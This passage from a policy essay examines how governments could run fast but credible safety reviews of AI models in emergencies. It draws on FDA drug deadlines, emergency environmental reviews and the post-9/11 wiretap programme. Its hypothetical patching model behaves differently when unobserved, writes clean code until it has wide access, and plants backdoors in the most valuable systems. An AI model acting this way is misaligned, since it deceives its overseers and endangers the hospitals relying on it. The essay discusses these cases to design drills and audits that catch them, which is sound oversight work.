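
The agency could get more data by testing the review process and the flaw-finding tools separately. One or two full drills a year would measure how long a review takes and test the decision. Even one drill can reveal a broken contract or a missing signature. Between full drills, reviewers could spend a few hours on each of many models, some flawed and some not. These short tests would estimate how well particular tools find flaws, but not how well the whole review does.

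The calculation also assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If organisers plant ten versions of the same backdoor, reviewers may catch all ten with one method and still miss every flaw of another kind. Organisers should vary the flaws and have different people design them. Accidental flaws may still be harder to catch than planted ones, so the true miss rate could exceed 26% even after ten successes.

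## Can a review be fast and still stop a release?

An expedited review is credible if it finishes while its findings can still affect the decision, catches serious flaws at a known rate, and sometimes ends in refusal.

A review can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The FDA authorised the CDC's Covid-19 test in one day, but its review was unlikely to catch the contamination that later caused trouble in public health laboratories. In the patching example, a 50-day review might catch nearly every backdoor, but officials would probably have given the hospitals the model under a waiver long before the review ended. Reviewers might find a backdoor within three days but have no power to stop the release. Reviewers who refused one model in ten at random would look strict but still pass 90% of the dangerous ones.

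Drills with planted flaws give a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss something. An agency's record of refusals is harder to interpret, because a long run of approvals may only mean that developers submit good models. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious flaw, and reviewers catch and refuse 90% of those. They would refuse 4.5% of all models, and ten reviews in a row would end without a refusal about 63% of the time. An outsider would have to see about 65 straight approvals before the run was suspicious at the usual 5% level. At two reviews a month, that would take nearly three years. An agency could provide evidence sooner by also publishing how many models it restricted or sent back for repair.

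### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA's drug reviews are evidence of how deadlines affect judgement. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide by set dates. By 2008 it was promising decisions on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required the FDA to meet its targets, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

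In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted how many drugs later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market. This happened to 14% of the drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of those it had approved at other times.

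The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had gaps too, and released the raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the corrections, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs approved in that period. The near-deadline rate was three times the other rate, down from nearly five times before the corrections.

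Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap is 2 to 18 percentage points, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap, but its size is uncertain.

Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, so doubtful approvals could bunch near the deadline even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a longer sample and, in supplementary analyses, matched similar drugs. They found that decisions piled up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Matching reduces the bias from difficult cases but can't remove it, because reviewers may have had doubts that the data don't record.

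Carpenter and colleagues also suggest, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that a deadline could do harm in the last stage of a review, when officials work out a drug's label and a plan for managing its risks. An agency that misses a deadline is visibly late and may lose funding, while the harm from a hasty approval appears years later, if it is noticed at all. But the researchers accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

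The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, replied, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The agency could meet its targets by either approving or refusing a drug, but Carpenter thought that in practice the targets amounted to pressure to approve.

A deadline can distort even a ten-month review, which is far longer than any emergency review of an AI model would last. Suppose that on day 12 of a 13-day review an expert notices that the patching model writes slightly different code when nobody seems to be checking. Investigating might take four days. Reviewers need a right to extend the review for a stated reason, and the agency should not count the extension as a failure. The agency could set strict targets for the early steps, such as getting access to the model, where haste is less likely to hide a flaw.

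### Environmental reviews in 14 or 28 days

In January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency. On 23 April the Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of federal land, announced much faster environmental reviews for energy projects. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. An agency writes a short environmental assessment if it expects no significant effects, and a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant ones.

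| | Normal procedure | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | up to 1 year | about 14 days |
| Environmental impact statement | up to 2 years | about 28 days |
| Public comment on an assessment | opportunities to comment | none required |
| Draft impact statement | published, usually with 45 days for comment | no duty to publish one |
| Comments before an impact statement | part of a longer process | usually about 10 days |

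The *Environmental Justice Tracker*, from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), lists oil, gas, coal, uranium and critical minerals among the eligible projects. E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month* compares the new comment periods with the usual ones. According to the Interior Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the procedures speed up compliance with three laws, on environmental review, historic preservation and endangered species, and other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, still apply in full.

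At least seven projects passed review. The first was the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, which the Interior Department approved 11 days after announcing the review (Mondaq's *DOI Exercises Authority Under Novel Emergency Authorities to Approve Uranium Mine*). The review of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana took 25 days, from 12 May to 6 June 2025, by the dates in Climate Litigation Database's *Signal Peak Energy, LLC v. Haaland*. A 14-day review cleared the expansion of Utah's Wildcat facility, which moves crude oil from lorries to trains (Bureau of Land Management's *BLM approves Wildcat oil loadout facility expansion*). Mining Connection's *Oil, Gas and Shale* reports that a 74-mile gas pipeline in Montana and three geothermal projects also passed. In August 2025 the department began a fast review of the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming (Mining Connection, 2025).

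The department may have refused other projects without announcing it, since agencies have more reason to announce approvals than refusals. Even if it has refused none, seven approvals are too few to prove that it never would, because a reviewer who refused one application in ten would still approve seven in a row about 48% of the time. Refusal also matters less under this law than at a release gate, because the law requires officials to study environmental harm but does not forbid them to approve a harmful project.

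The short reviews may have been adequate for some of these projects, because the pipeline follows an existing utility corridor and Velvet-Wood was an existing mine. The 25 days also leave out work that officials had done earlier. They were already preparing an impact statement for Bull Mountains in 2024, when a court refused to make them hurry, according to Earthjustice's *Federal Court Clarifies 2023 Changes to National Environmental Policy Act*.

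Wildcat is a more worrying case. According to Eagle County's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in 2023 the Bureau of Land Management promised a review with public comment, but ended the process after the applicant failed to supply information. The county says the application returned in May 2025 and the bureau approved it within weeks without inviting comments. The Colorado county is suing because trains from the facility run beside the Colorado River, where a derailment could spill oil. By leaving out the people along the line, the bureau saved time but lost reviewers who had a strong reason to look for problems.

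Eagle County also objects that the department uses the fast procedure only when an applicant asks for it, which would be odd in a true emergency. The approval record for Bull Mountains, OSMRE (2025), shows that the mine's owner did ask for it. If AI developers could choose between a normal review and an easier emergency one, those with something to hide would have the most reason to choose the easier one. A fast review that keeps the normal standard would not give them that reason.

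No court appears to have decided whether the Interior procedures are lawful. A coalition of states sued over the emergency order on 9 May 2025 and amended its complaint in January 2026 (Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*). In October 2026 the judge was still considering whether to dismiss the case, and asked how courts should treat one directive that leads to "hundreds of agency decisions" (Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*). In March 2026 conservation groups sued separately over Bull Mountains because the public never saw a draft impact statement, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Montana’s Bull Mountains Coal Mine Expansion, Trump’s Sham Energy Emergency* by Earthjustice, a legal group that opposes the mine's expansion.

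Courts can reject a claim of emergency power. In September 2026 a federal court ruled that a different department, Energy, had exceeded its authority by forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The plant had been due to close the year before. A ruling that late would do little to help hospitals that had already installed a flawed model's patches.

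### Examining evidence as it arrives

In a rolling review, a regulator examines each piece of evidence as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a complete application. Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, reviewed the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine this way. It normally allows 540 days for a new product. In its normal process, the company submits all its data at fixed milestones, the regulator replies with one list of questions, and each side waits while the other works. For the vaccine, Pfizer sent data as they came in and Swissmedic asked questions as they arose.

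Swissmedic authorised the vaccine on 19 December 2020, 64 days after receiving the first data, according to Killeen, Kermer and Troxler Saxer (2023) in *mRNA vaccine development during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The main trial was still running when those first data arrived. Its results became available in December, so Swissmedic decided less than three weeks later, having already read much of the other data.

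Rolling review was only one reason for the speed. The company and the regulator both worked long and irregular hours, and Swissmedic granted a temporary authorisation, which lets a company supply some of the required data later. Killeen and colleagues work for Pfizer and know its side of the process best. They also report that staffing was hard to plan because the work came whenever the trial produced data.

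An AI developer could give reviewers a nearly finished version of a model while training continues. In the hypothetical 13-day review, access, test preparation and expert probing take ten days. Reviewers could do that work on the early version, then spend three days comparing it with the finished model and repeating the most important tests. A minister would wait three days after the model was ready, and reviewers would do more testing in total than before.

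A rolling review works only if the early version of a model behaves like the finished one. A vaccine's formula stays the same during its main trial, but the last weeks of training can change a model's behaviour, so reviewers cannot assume that early results still hold. A rolling review also shows the developer what the reviewers are finding. The developer might then train the model until it passes those particular tests, which could hide a fault without removing it. Reviewers should therefore save some tests for the finished model.

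### Permission with limits

Reviewers who are fairly confident in a model could approve it for a few users first. In the patching example, they might choose 20 hospitals that have good backups and engineers who can read the code. If the patches caused no crashes there, the model could go to 200 hospitals, then to everyone. Developers can already release models this way. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners 12 days before its broad launch.

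Releasing to a small group first will reveal common accidents but may miss rare ones. If twenty hospitals ran a patch without a crash, a crash rate of up to 14% would still be plausible. Staged release also gives weak protection against deliberate deception, because a misaligned model could write clean patches until it had access to thousands of systems. Reviewers would still need to look for backdoors before the first stage.

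Permission can also expire. Swissmedic's temporary authorisation lapses unless the company supplies the data for an ordinary one, so the company has a reason to finish the work. Officials could allow the patching model for 14 days and require new evidence for any extension. The FDA's relaxed policies on Covid-19 tests had no expiry date, and hundreds of tests without a completed review were still on sale a year and a half later.

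An expiry date has little effect if officials can move it. US rules on historic preservation allow shortened emergency procedures only for work done within 30 days of a declared emergency, unless the responsible council extends that period. In March 2025 the council extended it for as long as the energy emergency lasts, according to the Attorney General of Washington's *First Amended and Supplemental Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed for the states that are suing. To make extensions harder, a law could require a second official to approve them and limit the number of renewals.

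A fuller review after release can find problems that no short review could. Pfizer's main trial had 43,548 volunteers, about half of whom presumably received the vaccine. A reaction that affects one person in 20,000 would occur about once in a trial of that size. After authorisation, Swiss doctors gave about 13.9 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines in 2021. Regulators and companies identified very rare severe allergic reactions and inflammation of the heart, and told doctors what to watch for. The official information for the Pfizer vaccine was revised 12 times that year.

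After an AI model installs patches, engineers could audit a random sample of them. If they checked 299 of 20,000 patched systems and found no backdoor, up to about 1% of the systems, or 200, could still plausibly contain one, even if the engineers caught every backdoor in the systems they checked. A model might also leave backdoors only in the most valuable systems, so the engineers should check all of those too. They would need to set the audit's date, its staff and the grounds for withdrawing the model before its release, while nobody yet has a reason to avoid the findings.

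### When the deadline passes without a decision

Lawmakers have to decide what happens if reviewers run out of time. Under release by default, the developer may release the model anyway, as OpenAI has proposed for cases where CAISI misses its deadline. This stops an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But when the agency misses a deadline because it is short of staff, the developer in effect gets a waiver, and developers could exploit this by sending incomplete documents or submitting several models at once.

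If the default is no release, the developer must hold the model back until reviewers decide. This gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but it also lets an agency use delay as a veto without ever showing that a project would do harm. For example, a federal judge in Oregon halted the Pentagon's freeze on American wind projects after finding that the department had probably missed its deadlines for reviewing the projects' effects on military readiness, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*.

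Which default does less damage depends on the emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers need four more days, that attackers break into 50 more organisations each day, and that the patching model would go to 20,000 organisations. Waiting costs 200 break-ins. Releasing a model that writes backdoors could open all 20,000 systems. If a backdoor is as bad as a break-in, and the model would stop the attacks at once, release is better only when the chance that the model is flawed is below:

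(extra days × break-ins per day) / systems exposed = (4 × 50) / 20,000 = 1%

Few reviewers could be that confident about a model they had not finished testing. But if attackers were breaking into 1,000 organisations a day, the threshold would rise to 20%, and many reviewers might accept the risk.

For models that could do widespread damage, the safer general rule is therefore to block release by default if the review misses its deadline, provided that somebody can openly overrule the block. When the deadline passed, the reviewers could report what they had finished and what remained. A named official would then have to sign either an extension or a waiver. This would prevent a model from being released unreviewed just because time had run out, and it would make the official responsible for any indefinite delay.

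A deadline can also do harm if it sets a maximum time for review but no minimum amount of work. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which used the energy emergency to speed up permits, told its districts that its template "establishes the slowest the permit process may move", according to the Washington Attorney General's complaint. An AI agency could add a minimum, such as a list of tests that reviewers must finish before anyone can approve a model, regardless of the deadline.

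### Releases that are hard to undo

All the limits on permission depend on someone being able to withdraw the model later, which nobody can do once the developer has published its weights. Law-abiding hospitals might stop using the model when its permission expired, but criminals would not. People with the weights can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. Reviewers should therefore complete the full review before anyone publishes weights, even in an emergency. The hospitals in the patching example need only access to the model, so the developer would have no urgent reason to publish its weights.

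Even a model on the developer's servers can become hard to withdraw once many organisations depend on it. Two months after the attack, thousands of hospitals might be using the patching model to fix new flaws every day and have moved their own engineers to other work. If auditors then found a backdoor, shutting the model off would leave the hospitals without protection against the next attack, so an official who would have refused the model on the first day might let it keep running.

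Hospitals could keep this choice open by retaining some engineers who can work without the model, saving a copy of each system before patching it, and practising a shutdown. The fuller review should also happen within the first few weeks, before the hospitals reorganise around the model. Removing the patches would still be a large job. If an engineer needed two hours to restore and check each system, 20,000 systems would take 40,000 hours, or a week's work for 1,000 engineers.

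## Would leaders choose a fast review over a waiver?

Deadlines, expiry dates and later audits don't protect anyone if a leader skips the review. In the patching example, a minister who could get a sound review in seven days might still send the model to the hospitals today. A rough calculation shows when the minister would be tempted to do this.

### Weighing a flaw against a delay

Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and *L* the loss if officials release it with that flaw. Let *s* be the share of flawed models that the review catches and stops, *d* the cost of each day's delay, and *t* the number of days the review takes. The review is better than a waiver when:

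*p* × *s* × *L* > *d* × *t*

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it. In an invented example, each day of delay causes 1 unit of loss and releasing a flawed model would cause 1,000.

| Chance of a flaw | Review | Loss prevented | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 days, catches 60% | 12 | 30 | waiver |
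| 2% | 7 days, catches 50% | 10 | 7 | review |
| 0.2% | 7 days, catches 50% | 1 | 7 | waiver |

The seven-day review misses more flaws than the 30-day one. An official who thinks the model has a 2% chance of a flaw will still wait for the seven-day review, but one who puts the chance at 0.2% will waive it.

The lowest chance of a flaw at which a review is worth the wait is:

*p* = (*d* × *t*) / (*s* × *L*)

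This is 5% for the 30-day review and 1.4% for the seven-day one. Preparation changes the decision only for officials whose estimate lies between those figures. Officials with a higher estimate would have accepted the 30-day review anyway, and those with a lower one will waive both. To persuade the official whose estimate is 0.2%, reviewers would have to finish in less than a day or show that flaws are more common than that. A published record of serious flaws in earlier models might persuade that official more than a faster review would.

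The calculation leaves out the harm from refusals. Suppose each refusal causes a harm of 30 because the hospitals lose the model, and reviewers mistakenly refuse 5% of sound models. At a 2% chance of a flaw, they would refuse about 5.9% of all models, for an average harm of 1.8 per review. The benefit of the seven-day review would fall from 10 to 8.2, which would leave it only just worthwhile.

A leader may also weigh the two kinds of harm unequally, because the attack is in the news every day while a backdoor may come to light only after the leader has left office. If the minister counts only half of the 1,000, the seven-day review prevents a loss of 5 and no longer seems worth the wait.

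### Wiretaps outside the court

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders had a fast legal procedure for urgent wiretaps. They used it heavily, but they also ran a secret programme that avoided it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally requires the government to get an order from a special court that meets in secret before conducting electronic surveillance in the United States for foreign intelligence. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which can include a terrorist group or its members. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance first and apply to the court afterwards. On 28 December 2001, a new law extended the time limit for applying from 24 hours to 72, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act,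 1994-2006*. If the judge refuses or the time runs out, the surveillance must stop.

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain communications into and out of the United States without a court order. The agency needed a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. Less than three months later, the time limit for emergency applications to the court was extended, but the White House continued the interceptions without court orders.

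The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), from a joint investigation by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency continued. The last authorisation expired on 1 February 2007, more than five years after the first.

Each renewal relied on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. If a draft was not compelling, CIA lawyers asked the analysts to revise it or provide more threat information. Staff came to call the later versions "scary memos". Analysts told the inspectors that the evidence of a threat from al-Qaeda was overwhelming, so the findings may have been sincere. But lawyers are unlikely to discover that an emergency has ended if they send weak cases back to be strengthened.

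### Was the emergency procedure too slow?

Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel when the programme began and later became Attorney General, thought critics misunderstood the 72-hour rule. In *Intercepting Al Qaeda* (2006), he explained that the Attorney General had to determine beforehand that an application would meet the law's requirements, and could not start a wiretap and find out later whether a judge agreed. NSA lawyers, then Justice Department lawyers, then the Attorney General had to approve each case before the wiretap began. Officials also had to prepare a full application within the 72 hours, with a legal brief and supporting declarations.

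Gonzales wanted intelligence officers to make these decisions themselves, because "even a very short delay" might allow an attack to succeed. In the model's terms, he thought each hour of delay was extremely harmful. He was concerned about the legal work required before surveillance could start, which a longer application deadline did little to shorten. The inspectors found that many senior intelligence officials shared this view. CIA officials also complained that the court did not always approve applications in time.

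Royce Lamberth, the court's chief judge until 2002, replied that the court had moved quickly. On 11 September he approved five warrants by mobile phone while stuck in his car in the smoke near the Pentagon, before officers reached him. News On 6's *Judge Criticizes Bush's Decision To Order Warrantless Wiretaps On People In U.S* (2007), an Associated Press story, reports that he approved others at home at three in the morning. Applications were normally 40 or 50 pages long, but in the days following the attacks he issued orders after an oral briefing from the FBI's director.

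Officials evidently found the emergency procedure usable. The Justice Department made 170 emergency requests in 2002, more than three times the total for the 23 years before the September 11 attacks, according to *Testimony of Attorney General John Ashcroft* (2003).

Lamberth and Gonzales may both have been right, because they were describing different steps. Even when a judge answers the phone at once, lawyers have already spent hours preparing the case. More lawyers and standard forms might have shortened that work, but the White House kept the programme so secret that few people could help. The inspectors found that tight limits on how many Justice Department lawyers and judges knew about the programme had caused avoidable workload problems in both the department and the court.

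Lamberth's account is also better evidence of speed than of quality. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation*, a Federal Judicial Center history (Reagan 2023), reports that the court had held a special meeting in November 2000 about the "troubling number" of inaccurate FBI affidavits. A judge acting on an oral briefing would have been even less likely to catch such mistakes.

### Secrecy and presidential power

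Leaders had other reasons to avoid the court. Gonzales called "speed, agility, and secrecy" essential to the programme in *Gonzales' Statement To Senate Panel*. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who was allowed to know about the programme. Even his supervisor was not. Lawyers there normally check each other's opinions, and the inspectors considered it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment.

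Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the President's power to conduct warrantless searches to protect national security. A declassified page from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) shows that he also objected to FISA's requirement that applicants describe the "places" or "facilities" the target was using, and a faster judge would still have needed that description.

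Gonzales later argued instead that Congress had authorised the surveillance when it passed a resolution allowing military force against those responsible for the attacks. On either theory, the President did not need a waiver. Tighter rules for granting waivers would have had little effect on leaders who believed they were acting lawfully without one.

The White House therefore probably fails the one-day test for 2001. The court could already decide within hours, yet leaders chose to keep the programme secret from most of its judges. Slow review may still have mattered for individual wiretaps, where hours of legal work could mean a missed call, but it does not explain why the White House showed the legal reasoning to so few people.

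### From the hospital room to the court orders

In late 2003 two Justice Department lawyers, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, concluded that Yoo's opinions did not support some of the programme's other secret activities. In March 2004 Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and the acting Attorney General, James Comey, refused to certify those activities. Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that refusing would put "thousands" of lives at risk. Gonzales and the President's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room, and the White House then renewed the programme without the department's agreement.

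Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials considered resigning. Six days after the renewal, Bush ended or changed the activities that the Justice Department thought unlawful. An internal reviewer had stopped part of a secret emergency programme, but apparently only because so many senior officials were ready to resign.

The interception of international communications continued outside the court for almost three more years. The administration began exploring ways to get the court's approval in the spring of 2005, and the *New York Times* revealed the programme that December. On 10 January 2007 a judge approved the surveillance. Gonzales wrote in the letter announcing this that the orders would allow "the necessary speed and agility" (reproduced in Senator Patrick Leahy, *The FISA Program*, 2007).

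The government got that speed through a broader kind of approval. Orders had usually covered a particular phone number or email address. As Mroczkowski (2015), in *In re Various Known and Unknown Agents of [Redacted]* explains, Judge Malcolm Howard accepted that an order could cover a whole gateway or cable that foreign targets used, with rules on how officials could search and use what they collected. An AI agency could similarly approve a class of minor updates in advance, but it would then examine each one less closely.

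The leaders had agreed to a review that allowed what they wanted, but the arrangement soon broke down because the court refused a later application to continue it. Congress loosened the law within months, in August 2007, and again in July 2008. The inspectors noted that the 2008 law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed under the programme he acknowledged.

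The case still gives some support for preparing. When Senator Arlen Specter complained about the delay, Gonzales answered that the application was not something "we could have pulled off the shelf", according to The Washington Times (2007). If lawyers had drafted and tested one before 2001, the government could have gone to the court sooner, though someone in the White House would still have had to want that. The Justice Department's inspector general thought there had been good reasons to begin the move to the court earlier, as the program changed from a temporary response into a permanent tool.

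The government also never properly measured the harm from delay that it cited to justify the programme. The CIA had no procedure for assessing how useful the programme's results were. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the results had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, disagreed and said the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers. If the person seeking a waiver can choose any estimate of the harm from a day's delay, almost every review will look too slow.

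### An emergency measured in hours

Some emergencies leave no time for a seven-day review. Suppose each hour of the attack did 10 units of harm. If the chance of a flaw were 2%, a review that caught half of all flaws would be worth waiting for only if it took an hour or less. Lamberth could decide by phone because the FBI had already gathered the facts, but AI reviewers would still have to run the tests.

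Officials would therefore need a list of models that reviewers had already examined for similar uses. If none of them could do the job, a waiver might be the right choice. Its limits could follow the emergency rule in FISA. A named official would have to certify beforehand that the model was likely to pass. Reviewers would start testing at the same time, and the hospitals would have to stop using the model after 72 hours unless the reviewers approved it.

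Stopping the model would not remove backdoors it had already installed, so officials should also limit how many organisations it reaches in those 72 hours. If it reached only 200 of 20,000, and the harm grew in proportion to the number, the possible loss would fall from 1,000 units to 10. The other 19,800 would have to wait, which is a serious drawback if attackers are breaking in every hour. Officials could choose the 200 organisations where a break-in would do the most immediate harm.

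### A fast lane for everybody

An emergency procedure can become routine. By March 2003 Ashcroft had authorised more than 170 emergency searches since the September 11 attacks, compared with 47 by other attorneys general over 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. He did not necessarily abuse the procedure, since the government was investigating far more suspected terrorists and still had to apply to the court in each case.

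Routine use of the fast review would do more harm if it were weaker than the normal one. In the invented example, the 30-day review prevents a loss of 12 units and the seven-day review a loss of 10, so the longer review is better only if its 23 extra days cause a loss of less than 2 units in total, or about 0.09 units a day. In calm times the loss from delay might well be smaller than that, but a developer with a product to sell will say it is larger.

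Developers should therefore not be able to declare an emergency themselves, as applicants in effect could under the Interior Department's fast procedure. A separate official could declare the emergency for a fixed period, and every model that passed the fast review could get a full review afterwards. The 45-day renewals of Bush's programme show why a second person should have to approve extensions. A legislature could take over that decision after the second or third extension.

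### Pressure to shorten ordinary reviews

Once reviewers have shown that they can finish in seven days, developers will ask, sometimes with good reason, why ordinary reviews take 30. If the other 23 days went to paperwork and waiting for a free reviewer, the agency should cut those days for everyone.

If reviewers used the extra days to find flaws, cutting those days would let more flawed models through. If each model has a 2% chance of a flaw, a review that catches 50% of flaws instead of 60% lets through one more flawed model for every 500 reviewed. Nobody would notice that from a few months of releases, so a government could shorten the review and see no ill effects for years. An agency could test for the difference by planting flaws in models, giving the same models to one team for seven days and another for 30, and publishing how many flaws each team missed.

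A minimum list of required tests would also let reviewers work faster without dropping any evidence. Refusing to build fast review capacity would offer little protection, because politicians can shorten reviews without it, as Trump did with Executive Order 14409.

### A rival that does not wait

A government may fear that a rival state will release its own AI models without review and gain an advantage. In the model, this increases the harm from each day of delay. If a day of delay does 3 units of harm instead of 1, the seven-day review does 21 and is worth the wait only when the chance of a flaw is above 4.2%.

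Only the days that hold up the release count towards this loss. A rolling review that needed three more days at the end would cause a loss of 9 units. If reviewers still caught half of all flaws, the review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw was above 1.8%. A week's delay in release also need not shorten the country's lead by a week, because the developer's researchers can keep working on the next model.

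A rival's haste does not make a country's own model any safer. A government that installed a misaligned model across its military networks to stay ahead could end up weaker than if it had waited a week. A rival that skipped its own review would run the same risk.

A race between states can also last for decades, so this argument, like the Pentagon's waiver board, could make waivers routine. The case for a waiver is stronger when officials can name a specific advantage the country would lose within days. For example, if an enemy were already using a new model to attack hospitals, three days might matter a lot.

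### Making a waiver harder to choose

A leader who doubts the risk might still accept a review if bypassing it carried a cost of its own. If that cost is *w*, the leader will choose the review when:

*p* × *s* × *L* + *w* > *d* × *t*

For the official who puts the chance of a flaw at 0.2%, the seven-day review prevents an expected loss of 1 unit but causes a loss of 7. That official would prefer the review only if bypassing it meant losing more than 6 units.

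One way to discourage bypasses is to make leaders publish their reasons. Within a week of any bypass, a leader could have to disclose it, along with the harm they had expected from a day's delay and the longest review they would have accepted. They could give secret details to a committee of the legislature in writing. Investigators could later compare the harm the leader had expected with what happened.

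The written record matters because people remember secret briefings differently. The NSA gave members of Congress and their staff about 49 briefings on Bush's programme, 17 of them before the newspaper reports. Gonzales recalled that congressional leaders at a White House meeting in March 2004 reached a consensus that the programme should continue. Three of those present, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, later denied this. Publicity may not change a leader's course, however. The administration had already begun looking for a way to get the court's approval when the newspaper reports appeared, and it did not get the orders until 13 months later.

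A second method is to require a signature that others want to see before they cooperate. No law required the Attorney General to certify Bush's programme, but Gonzales told the inspectors that the certification reassured the NSA and the private companies that were cooperating. That is partly why Comey's refusal to sign mattered. Hospitals could agree in advance to install an emergency model only if the head of the review team had signed for it. A leader who overruled the reviewers would then also have to persuade thousands of hospitals to install the model.

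The law can also reward companies for insisting on a review. FISA protects communications companies from lawsuits when they help with surveillance under a court order or an emergency request that complies with the Act. A similar rule could protect developers and hospitals that use a model after an expedited review, and leave them open to lawsuits if they use one released under a waiver. Their lawyers would then have a reason to ask for the review. This would be fair only if reviewers were available at once, because otherwise hospitals under attack would have to either go without the model or risk being sued for using it.

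The cheapest measure may be to start the review automatically. Leaders often need several days to decide whether they want a model at all. If the seven-day review began when the emergency did, and the minister took three days to decide, only four days would remain. Finishing the review would then be worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of a flaw above 0.8%, and a minister who still wanted a waiver would have to halt tests already under way.
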